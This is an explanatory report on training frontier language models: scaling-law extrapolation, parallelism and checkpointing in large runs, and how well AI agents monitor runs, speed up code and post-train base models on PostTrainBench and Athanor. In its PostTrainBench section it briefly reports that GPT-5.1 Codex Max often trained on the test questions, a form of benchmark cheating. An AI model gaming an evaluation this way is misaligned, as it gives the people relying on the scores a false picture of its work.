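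This example also assumes the irreducible loss is known, but researchers have to estimate it. When Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data and diverged far from it, mostly because the estimates of irreducible loss varied so much. A trainer therefore shouldn't choose a recipe just because it has the lowest predicted loss at a distant scale.

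A recipe may also fall behind at larger sizes only because nobody retuned its hyperparameters. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) warns that adjusting hyperparameters incorrectly with size makes the fitted scaling law worse, so it fits separate settings for every architecture. Some designs do improve relative to others as compute grows. For networks that pass text through the same layers several times, the best number of passes increased with compute, and in one comparison a competing design needed 2.2 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

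### Improvements that grow with scale

The Transformer was an improvement of this kind. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, using models of up to 29 million parameters. To reach an easy target loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. The fitted curves imply about 77 times as much at 2017 compute budgets. A researcher limited to the smallest runs would have greatly underestimated the Transformer's advantage at larger scales.

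Most other improvements in the study were modest and had about the same multiplier at every size tested. These included later refinements to the Transformer's activation functions, normalisation and handling of word order. The choice between Adam, the basis of AdamW, and a simpler optimiser also made a similar difference at every size, whereas the newer optimisers' advantage over AdamW shrank at larger sizes.

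Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the innovations it tested gave less than a tenfold gain in small runs. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, it estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data for a factor of 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. These figures are uncertain because they extend results from very small models to budgets about a million times as large, and because researchers have put much less effort into tuning LSTMs at scale.

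An agent that keeps a change only if it helps in a short trial would reject an idea that does slightly worse in small runs but scales better. The paper raises the possibility of such ideas, although its main example, the Transformer, was already ahead in small runs. To find them, a trainer would need to keep some ideas that lose in small runs but fall behind by less as the runs get larger.

Several changes together can also yield less than the product of their separate gains. The individual improvements over the LSTM multiply to a factor of 21.7, but combining them gave only 7.9. A trainer that has tested ten changes one at a time therefore still has to test them together.

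### An agent that rechecked only when told

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes how one agent developed an unusual image-recognition network over about ten weeks. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time, using about 2,400 processor-hours. It began with models of up to about 6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The researchers then moved it to a 22-million-parameter model and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three of its earlier choices reversed. The table gives the effect of each on accuracy, in percentage points.

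| Choice | Smaller model, CIFAR-10 | Larger model, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on blends of two images (mixup) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Making the target answers less certain (label smoothing) | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| No longer skipping layers at random (removing drop-path) | +0.46 | −0.60 |

The agent carried its old settings over without comment and rechecked them only after a person told it to retune the recipe. It then needed several experiments to recover. Size isn't the only possible cause, since the dataset changed too, and Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the first two reversals to the larger number of classes. The agent's failure to recheck its settings unprompted matters either way, because moving to a large run usually changes several conditions at once.

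One proposal is to label each accepted finding with the conditions under which it held, and to retest the most important ones whenever those conditions change. This would be easy to add to an agent's instructions, but many automated searches don't yet include it. Yang acknowledges that the dissertation's automated research procedure doesn't test whether its best small-scale ideas transfer. The changes from Karpathy's autoresearch carried over to a larger model, but AutoData's gain in bits per byte did not.

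### How a careful trainer would scale up

Lourie and colleagues propose tuning small models thoroughly and then making four checks before scaling up:

1. The best scores follow the statistical pattern expected when a random search has come close to the optimum.
2. Tuning gets easier as the model grows.
3. Models with equal loss do equally well on actual tasks.
4. A scaling law fitted to the smaller models predicts the loss of a larger one.

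They tested this on the old question of whether a Transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal values in a stable range, should go before or after each block's main computation. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". The new experiments trained models of 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters and used about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion. Placing the layers before the main computation worked better at the sizes tested and was easier to tune.

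The extrapolation was less clear. If each design had its own irreducible loss, placing the layers after would eventually give better results, but if both had the same irreducible loss, placing them before would remain better. Lourie and colleagues chose "before" based on all the evidence, and they already knew the field agreed. An agent with a new question would have to make this judgment without knowing the answer. The method also applies only to changes in the model, not the data.

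*ArchSpace* gives a procedure that a trainer could follow directly. The baseline and the changed architecture use the same data, tokenizer and test text. The first phase trains both at five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and fits a curve to the results. One run at each budget takes 1.4 × 10^20 operations in total. That is enough to test a small change, because it can reuse the baseline's settings. A larger change needs four to six model sizes at each budget, and perhaps 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each size, which raises the total to as much as 1.4 × 10^22 operations.

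A trainer should give more of this compute to the largest trials, because an error in them affects the prediction most. In an example by Lourie and colleagues, each run uses four times as much compute as a run at the next size down. The largest size gets about 20% fewer runs than the second largest but about three times the compute. They have not yet tried this plan in practice.

The accuracy of a prediction also depends on the formula fitted. According to *Skaling* (2026), the standard scaling law can be wrong by several per cent when a large model is trained on little data or a small model on a lot. Adding one constant that lets the law's two penalties interact reduces extrapolation errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. *ArchSpace* uses a formula of this type and predicts the losses of its trial runs with an average error of about 0.25%. But at Chinchilla's scale, 0.25% of the total loss is about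 3% of the reducible loss, which is as large as the new recipe's lead in the crossing-curves example. Developers can therefore use a fitted curve to detect that a large run is going badly, but not to choose reliably between two recipes with similar performance.

The trainer therefore has to compare them again at each larger size. In its second phase, *ArchSpace* trains 1-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens, then on 10 billion tokens of longer documents. It searches again for the best learning rate and batch size because the best measured settings differ from the predicted ones. It compares models only at the end of each stage.

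The checks should become stricter as runs become more expensive. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) compared two automated research systems whose experiments differed in cost by a factor of nearly 1,000. Reviewing a change before running it was worthwhile only for the expensive experiments. For the others, undoing bad changes afterwards was enough.

The trainer also needs a rule for when to stop testing. A change that saves 5% of a run the size of Chinchilla's saves about 3 × 10^22 operations, roughly twice what the most thorough set of trials uses. If only one proposed change in ten works, testing every proposal that thoroughly would use far more compute than it saved. It makes sense to start with one run per compute budget and give the full search only to changes that pass. For a final run of 10^22 operations, the full search would use more compute than the run itself.

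A reasonable rule is to drop a single change if the trend in its multiplier, allowing for noise, points below 1.05 at the final size, since Reflection AI treats smaller savings as noise. In the crossing-curves example, the new recipe's multipliers in the first three trials are 1.22, 1.13 and 1.05, and the trend implies 0.97 in the next, so a careful trainer would reject the recipe even though it won all three trials. If a larger run misses its predicted loss by much more than the usual error, the trainer should find the cause before going further.

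## Running the large job and making it fast

After settling on a recipe, the trainer has to turn it into a program that runs on thousands of processors for weeks. Most of the problems have known solutions, so the work is closer to engineering than research, but mistakes waste a lot of compute. Beam's pre-training used 6,144 processors, so every hour the run was stalled would have wasted 6,144 processor-hours.

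### Dividing the model

A large model doesn't fit on one processor. Training with AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which store the parameter in two number formats, its gradient (the correction calculated from the latest batch) and two running averages that AdamW uses. A model with Beam's 501 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 terabytes, not counting intermediate results. NVIDIA's H100, a common training processor, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill about 100 of them.

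Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across processors, which then exchange partial results within every layer and so need very fast connections. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of processors a few layers, and each group passes its output to the next. Data parallelism copies this whole arrangement, feeds each copy different text, and averages their gradients before every update. A model like Beam can also keep different experts on different processors.

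Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes one such arrangement, used to train the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Eight processors shared each matrix, 16 groups of processors shared the layers, and there were 128 copies of the model, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 processors.

These numbers interact with the recipe. In a pipeline, the last group of processors has nothing to do until the first text reaches it, and the first group runs out of work before the last one finishes. If there are p groups and each copy's share of the batch comes in m parts, the simplest schedule leaves the processors idle for a fraction

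(p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

of the time. Llama 3's batch gave each copy 16 sequences of text. With p = 16 and m = 16, the processors would be idle 48% of the time. With m = 128 the figure would be about 10%, but the batch would be eight times larger, which could make the model learn less from each token. Meta used a more complicated schedule that reduced the idle time.

Even so, Llama 3's training reached only 38% to 43% of the processors' theoretical speed. A trainer whose program reached 20% would need about twice as much processor time for the same run. That would halve its compute multiplier, measured in processor-hours, however good its recipe was. Public programs such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM can divide the work among processors, but the trainer still has to choose the settings, and an unusual architecture may need new code.

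### Interruptions and checkpoints

All the processors have to finish their part before each update, so one failure usually stops the whole run. Over 54 days of Llama 3's pre-training, Meta counted 466 interruptions. Forty-seven were planned, for example to upgrade software, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

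The individual processors used to train Llama 3 were quite reliable. The run had about one unexpected interruption per 2,100 processor-days, so a single processor would run for nearly six years between interruptions. Interruptions become frequent when a run uses many processors at once. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI President* (2026) reports an interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model trained on more than 100,000 processors. At Llama 3's failure rate, a run of that size would stop about every 30 minutes, although newer machines and software may do better.

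To limit the damage, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the optimiser's state from which training can resume. Saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after each failure, while saving too often wastes time on the saving itself. If each save pauses training for a time δ and failures come at an average interval M, the fraction of time lost with saves every T minutes is roughly

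δ/T + T/(2M)

The second term is there because a failure destroys, on average, half an interval of work. The loss is smallest at T = √(2δM), a rule that John Young published in 1974. Suppose a save takes one minute. With a failure every three hours, the program should save about every 19 minutes, and it loses about 10% of its time. With a failure every 30 minutes, it should save about every 8 minutes, and it loses about 26%. Cutting the pause to five seconds brings that down to about 7%, so very large runs need fast checkpoints. (These figures leave out the time it takes to restart.)

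Meta kept more than 90% of its training time productive. Only three interruptions in those 54 days needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest. A trainer could therefore deal with most hardware failures by setting up ordinary tools properly, without diagnosing each one.

### Problems that don't stop the run

Some faults are harder to handle because the program keeps running. A processor may slow down without failing, and all the others then wait for it at every update.

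The loss may also jump suddenly. It spiked about 20 times while Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model it described in 2022. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text, and the spike did not return. The same batches caused no spike when the team trained on them from a different checkpoint, so the spikes seemed to come from the combination of particular text and a particular state of the model.

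When the loss spikes, whoever watches the run has to decide whether to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Many small spikes disappear by themselves, so going back every time would waste compute, but waiting too long is worse if the model never recovers. Smaller models are only a partial guide, because the PaLM team saw spikes in its largest model that it didn't see in its smaller ones.

Silent bugs are the most dangerous problem because the loss still falls and the run appears healthy. In October 2024, the software company Unsloth drew attention to one in widely used training programs. When a batch is too large for memory, a program processes it in parts and combines the results. The faulty programs weighted the parts equally even if they contained different amounts of text, so models still learned, but somewhat worse than they should have. Suppose one part has 100 tokens with an average loss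 of 3.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2.0. The correct average, which counts every token equally, is 2.1. The bug gives 2.5 because it counts each token in the short part nine times as much as each token in the long part.

Hardware can cause silent errors too. Six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training came from processors that produced wrong results without reporting a fault. That count includes only the cases Meta detected.

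Engineers look for silent bugs by comparing results that should match. A batch processed in parts should give the same gradient as the same batch processed whole, and a model divided over 16 processors should give nearly the same output as the same model on one processor. Comparing the loss with the scaling law's prediction can also reveal a bug, but not one that was already in the small trials, because the prediction will include its effect.

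### How well agents look after a run

The most detailed figures on agents at this kind of work come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured how the company's own researchers use coding agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

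OpenAI also estimated agents' success rates by type of task for 1 August to 18 October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running a finished model and delivering its answers. Training a successor also requires inference code, because in reinforcement learning the successor writes an enormous number of attempted answers, and slow inference slows the whole process.

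According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's earlier success rates came from an AI classifier that judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The data was a random 2% of conversations from January to July, according to a comment in the paper's discussion on the forum LessWrong. In those months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

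OpenAI updated the method for the November figures, which count only successes without intervention. The company cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) says that stronger models and better choices about delegation could both explain the improvement. The rates also cover only tasks that people chose to give to an agent, which may be easier than the full range of problems in a large run.

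The 79% is encouraging, but it is a rate per task, and a run that lasts weeks needs a lot of monitoring. If a run contained ten independent problems and an agent handled each one correctly 79% of the time, it would handle all ten correctly only about 9% of the time. In practice, a later check can catch what an earlier one missed, so the real odds are probably better. The harm from a miss also varies, from a few minutes of lost work to a ruined model. And a silent bug may not show up until long after a conversation has ended, so a classifier that scores the conversation could count the task as a success.

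Agents seem to be good at tracing faults once somebody knows that something is wrong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time in the running jobs until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. OpenAI's evidence is similar but less quantitative. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, and OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team stopped holding them.

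The crash is a favourable example because an agent can see immediately whether a job still crashes. Across Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46% because the tasks and methods were different.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude makes good decisions in the middle of an investigation, such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that knew how the session ended then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was better 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's was better 64% of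 the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. An agent that replaced the engineers would therefore fix some of their mistakes but also lose some of their good decisions.

People still make the largest decisions at both companies. The Rundown AI recounts an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. OpenAI's staff decide whether to scale up or pause a system. None of these figures measures an agent managing a frontier training run alone from start to finish.

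### Speeding up the code

Agents are better suited to making a program faster than to monitoring it, because they can time the program after every change. The best-known early result on a frontier model came from AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Its Gemini models propose changes to a program, software scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

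One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a processor. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into blocks, and its speed depends on the size of the blocks. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the size, which made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did. This shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days instead of the months engineers would have needed.

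Saving 1% on a large run is valuable. Beam's pre-training took about 4 million processor-hours, so a 1% saving would be about 40,000 of them, nearly three times what Prime Intellect's agents used in their two-week search.

Anthropic's own test gives a far larger number. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

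The models all had the same task, so the progress between them is real. The human comparison covers a working day at most, and an expert with a month might get much further than a factor of 4. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up of real training.

### From a faster part to a faster run

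Two separate limits explain why a trainer could score 52 on this test and save only a few per cent of a large run. The first is Amdahl's law. If a component takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast, because the other components take as long as before.

AlphaEvolve's results allow a rough estimate of p. A kernel that is 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its former time, which saves 19%. Since this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 0.01/0.19, or 5.3%, of that time. The table compares the savings from larger speed-ups of this kernel with the savings from speeding up a component that takes up half the time.

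| Speed-up of the component | Total time saved if it takes up 5.3% | Total time saved if it takes up 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23 times | 1.0% | 9% |
| 4 times | 4.0% | 38% |
| 52 times | 5.2% | 49% |
| No time at all | 5.3% | 50% |

Speeding up the small component 52 times instead of 4 hardly makes the whole program faster, so an agent would do better to work on another part. Amdahl's law also applies to people. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became a bottleneck.

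Amdahl's law explains only part of the gap, because Anthropic's test measures the speed of a whole training program, though a small one. The second limit is the hardware. A program that does the same arithmetic in the same number format can become 52 times as fast only if it starts at less than 2% of the processor's maximum speed. Llama 3's training already ran at about 41% of maximum speed on 16,384 processors, so even perfect code would have made it only about 2.4 times as fast (1/0.41). A coarser number format could roughly double that limit, but it might make the model worse.

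Much of the remaining 59% is also hard to recover, because it includes time processors spend waiting for data from one another. A small training program involves little or none of this waiting, so an agent can do very well on Anthropic's test without learning to reduce it.

Later gains on systems that engineers had already tuned are closer to AlphaEvolve's than to 52. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves the company's models. This cut the cost of serving by 20%, so the same money pays for 1.25 times as much output. That is a large gain for a production system, and it came in the type of work at which OpenAI's agents succeed only a quarter of the time without help.

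## Post-training the raw model

Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a lot but often fails to give usable answers. Given a multiple-choice question, it may write more questions instead of answering, or give the right answer in a form that the grading program can't read. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science on which random guessing would score 25%.

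*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three ways to turn a raw model into a useful one: fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Agents have mostly used the first and third. The most successful agents have added self-distillation and weight merging, which need no outside model.

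### The methods

Fine-tuning uses the same calculation as pre-training, but on pairs of a question x and a good answer y. The program adjusts the parameters to lower

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given the question and the answer so far. The agent has to choose the examples, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Fine-tuning quickly teaches a model the right format. If the examples contain long worked solutions, it also teaches the model to reason before answering.

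In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the version of reinforcement learning that agents use most, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program scores them. If answer i gets the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones each earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

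If the model's eight answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce a mix of right and wrong answers in only about 8% of groups of eight, while one that solves it half the time will do so in more than 99%. Agents therefore usually fine-tune the model first, to raise its success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

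In self-distillation, the model answers a set of training problems, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model fine-tunes on the rest. The agent can also select among the correct answers. Keeping the shortest ones, for example, should teach the model to be brief.

Weight merging combines finished models without any training. Models that started from the same base have the same parameters in the same places, so a program can simply average them. It can also extrapolate. If θ₀ stands for the base model's parameters and θₘ for the merged model's, then

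θ = θ₀ + f(θₘ − θ₀)

gives the merged model itself when f = 1, and a model 20% further from the base when f = 1.2. A parameter that was 0.10 in the base and 0.15 in the merged model becomes 0.16. Nobody can predict reliably which combination will be best, but an agent can make one in minutes and needs processor time only to evaluate it.

### Ten hours on one processor

PostTrainBench, published in March 2026, tests how well an agent can post-train a model alone. Rank and colleagues gave each agent one base model, one test to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 processor. The agents got no starter code or training data. The four base models, which had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were each paired with seven tests, for 28 combinations.

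The overall score is a weighted average in which each test's weight is proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

where the official model is the version that the base model's developer post-trained. With these weights, the overall score also reveals what share of the gap between the base and official models an agent closes on an average test. The base models scored 7.5% overall and the official ones 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, so it closed (23.2 − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5), or 36%, of the gap.

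The table shows its scores on each test, averaged over the four base models. The second column of scores is for the base models without post-training, when the prompt includes a few worked examples.

| Test | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official model | Share of gap closed by Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
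| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

Most of the agent's success came from function calling, in which a model must write a correct command for another program. On the other six tests combined, ten hours of work by the best agent achieved slightly less than putting a few examples in the prompt. The apparent progress on GPQA only brought the models up to random guessing. Rank and colleagues expect agents to get from 7.5% to around 30% fairly easily, because teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers is enough. Going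 further probably requires better methods.

Agents beat the official models in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. On the same test, an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official version. Google's developers wanted a model that could do many things, while the agent had only one test to improve on. GPT-5.1 Codex Max was erratic, averaging only 30.8% on function calling across all four base models. It also often trained on the test questions, a form of cheating covered in a later section.

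The agents used a narrow range of methods. All of them relied mainly on fine-tuning, and only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents tried fine-tuning on preferences only once, although that method was designed for tasks like creative writing, where they closed the least of the gap.

The agents also managed their time badly. Claude Opus 4.5, training Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions, started a job on 203,178 examples that would have taken nearly 15 hours, and it timed out after almost six. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7%, and a last run on 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. Other agents often stopped after two or three hours, although longer runs tended to score higher.

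The agents in *PostTrainBench* meet the first of the three standards, since they improved smaller models. On average they fall far short of the second, which requires matching the experts' recipe at equal compute, but the experts had more compute, since official post-training takes thousands of processor-hours. Newer agents have done better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and the version of *PostTrainBench* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 reports a best score of 27.9%, or 47% of the gap.

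### Organising the agent's work

Agents have little trouble getting the post-training software to run. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analysed 1,338 attempts at PostTrainBench's tasks, with an average of 3.82 training runs and 13.80 evaluations each. The agents reliably completed the whole process and improved on the base model in every test. In one attempt, Claude Code trained four versions of a model in four hours and raised its score on school arithmetic from 10% to 65%. It then kept adjusting the learning rate, resampling the data and adding training passes. The paper concludes that execution is not the main constraint and that improving it would add little.

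*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several teams' attempts to raise agents' scores by organising the agents' work. AutoTrainess gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log, and restricts what it can do at each step. DataMaster arranges different attempts at data preparation into a tree and keeps what it learns from each. ANDES adds a reviewer that pushes the agent to explore different directions. *RSI-Dojo* instead produces large numbers of post-training tasks for training the agents, so that the model itself learns the skill rather than relying on the surrounding software.

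In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), agents optimise the recipe in a structured form. The benchmark Agent² RL-Bench focuses on whether agents can engineer reinforcement learning, the method that most agents in PostTrainBench never tried. Like PostTrainBench, these efforts mostly aim to produce a separate model for each task, whereas a useful assistant has to do many things with one set of parameters, so at best they meet the first standard.

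### Athanor: four agents and four days

The most complete attempt to train such a general model is *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by ByteDance and three American universities. *Athanor* used a team of four agents running Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight processors, to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Their one-sentence instruction was to raise the model's average score on six tasks as high as possible. The tasks covered mathematics, logic puzzles, programming, general knowledge, following instructions, and acting in ALFWorld, a text-based household game.

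The agents had 447 public datasets and starter code for fine-tuning, GRPO and merging, all of which they could edit or replace. They could read the web, but they could not call or download any other model, so they could not directly use a stronger model as a teacher. A separate program ran their jobs and scored the results. Zhou and colleagues also kept a second set of six tasks, unknown to the agents, that tested the same abilities with different questions.

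Earlier versions of Athanor required a form for every recipe and an approval for every experiment. Zhou and colleagues removed these rules because the rules hindered stronger agents more than they helped them. This suggests that the structure AutoTrainess imposes may lose its value as agents improve.

The table shows the average score on the six visible tasks after each stage of the recipe, from the base model to the final one. The scores come from the evaluation that the agents used during the campaign.

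| Stage | What the agents did | Score | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 16.1 | – |
| Fine-tuning | Three agents each trained on 369,000 to 602,000 examples | 46.8 to 49.7 | 185 |
| Reinforcement learning | The same three agents ran GRPO on problems with checkable answers | 59.6 to 61.7 | 306 |
| Merging | One agent took a weighted average of the three models | 63.3 | 0 |
| Extrapolation | Two agents moved merged models further from the base | 64.0 and 65.5 | 0 |
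| Self-distillation and more averaging | Two agents fine-tuned on the shortest correct answers, then averaged their models | 66.1 | 149 |

Fine-tuning produced about two thirds of the total gain. Part of that gain came from code that people had written, since the starter code reached 36.4 with its default settings and without any research.

#### A fault in the fine-tuned models

The agents then did their best piece of research. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Programs usually pick one at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. On five of the six tasks, the evaluator instead used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

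One agent examined the answers that its fine-tuned model had failed to finish within the length limit. It counted an answer as a loop if the last 6,000 characters compressed to under 15% of their size, since repetitive text compresses well. On the programming task, 331 of the 351 unfinished answers were loops, as were 238 of 292 on the logic task. In mathematics only 46 of 486 were loops, so most of those answers were too long rather than repetitive.

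GRPO did not help at first because it trained the model on sampled answers, which rarely loop, so the loops never got a low reward. After 25 steps the agent stopped the run and changed the code so that a quarter of the training answers used greedy decoding. A looping answer now scored 0 while some other answers to the same problem were correct, so it got a negative advantage and became less likely.

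After 20 steps with the new code, loops on a small validation set fell from 86 to 18. The agent's model rose from 49.7 to 57.3 on the full evaluation, although the agent had also rebuilt its set of training problems, which may explain some of the improvement. The other three agents adopted the change within six hours of its first use.

The idea is small, but the agent came up with it unprompted by reading the model's answers. After the campaign, Zhou and colleagues evaluated the finished model again, using sampling on every task and a longer limit. It scored slightly higher than before, which suggests that the idea was not just an adaptation to the original evaluator.

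#### Combining the agents' models

For the first 15.8 hours, the agents read one another's files but left no notes and shared no models. The human operator then told them that the result would depend on the best model any of them submitted, which was missing from their instructions. The first agent to respond fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later. The operator gave no research advice during the campaign, but this message changed the research. From hour 21, every new best model combined the work of several agents.

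In one early merge, an agent averaged two teammates' models that had each scored about 57, and the merged model scored 59.95. The agent wrote in its notes that averaging helps when the models are equally strong and have different histories, but not when a strong model is averaged with weaker ones.

Extrapolation involved a trade-off between logic and general knowledge. As the factor f rose from 1.0 to 1.2, the logic score rose from 56.4 to 63.0, but the general knowledge score began to fall beyond 1.1. The agent first measured a score of 64.58 at f = 1.2, but the average of four evaluations was only 63.97. The agents learned to allow for lucky first scores. Of the 23 models they evaluated again, 19 had scored higher the first time than on average later.

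Self-distillation added little. For the first round, an agent sampled four answers to each problem and kept the shortest correct one, which left 4,840 answers. Fine-tuning on these raised the score by 1.0 point, and later rounds changed it by at most 0.2 points.

#### How good the result was

Zhou and colleagues compared the agents' final model with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, Alibaba's own post-trained version of the base model. In the evaluation after the campaign, the agents' model scored 67.3 on the visible tasks, Alibaba's scored 66.5, and the base model scored 15.9. On the hidden tasks, they scored 48.2, 47.9 and 9.2, respectively.

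The two models are best regarded as tied, because none of the differences between their scores is statistically significant. On the original evaluation, which Zhou and colleagues chose before the campaign, Alibaba's model scored slightly higher, with 66.4 to 66.1 on the visible tasks and 48.0 to 46.7 on the hidden ones. They added the second evaluation because the first one's length limits cut off the answers of Alibaba's reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

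The averages are equal, but the scores differ greatly between tasks. The table gives the scores on the hidden tasks in the second evaluation, including those of Alibaba's best reasoning model of the same size.

| Ability | Base model | Agents' model | Alibaba's instruct model | Alibaba's reasoning model (Thinking-2507) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Logic | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
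| Programming | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
| General knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Household game | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| Average | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 63.0 |

The agents' model is well behind the instruct model on mathematics and logic. It makes up for this on other tasks, especially the household game, where the agents had trained it on expert demonstrations. Without the game, it would trail the instruct model by 1.2 points in this table and by 4.2 points under the original evaluation. Alibaba's developers were not targeting these six tasks in particular, so the choice of tasks probably favoured the agents somewhat, even on hidden questions.

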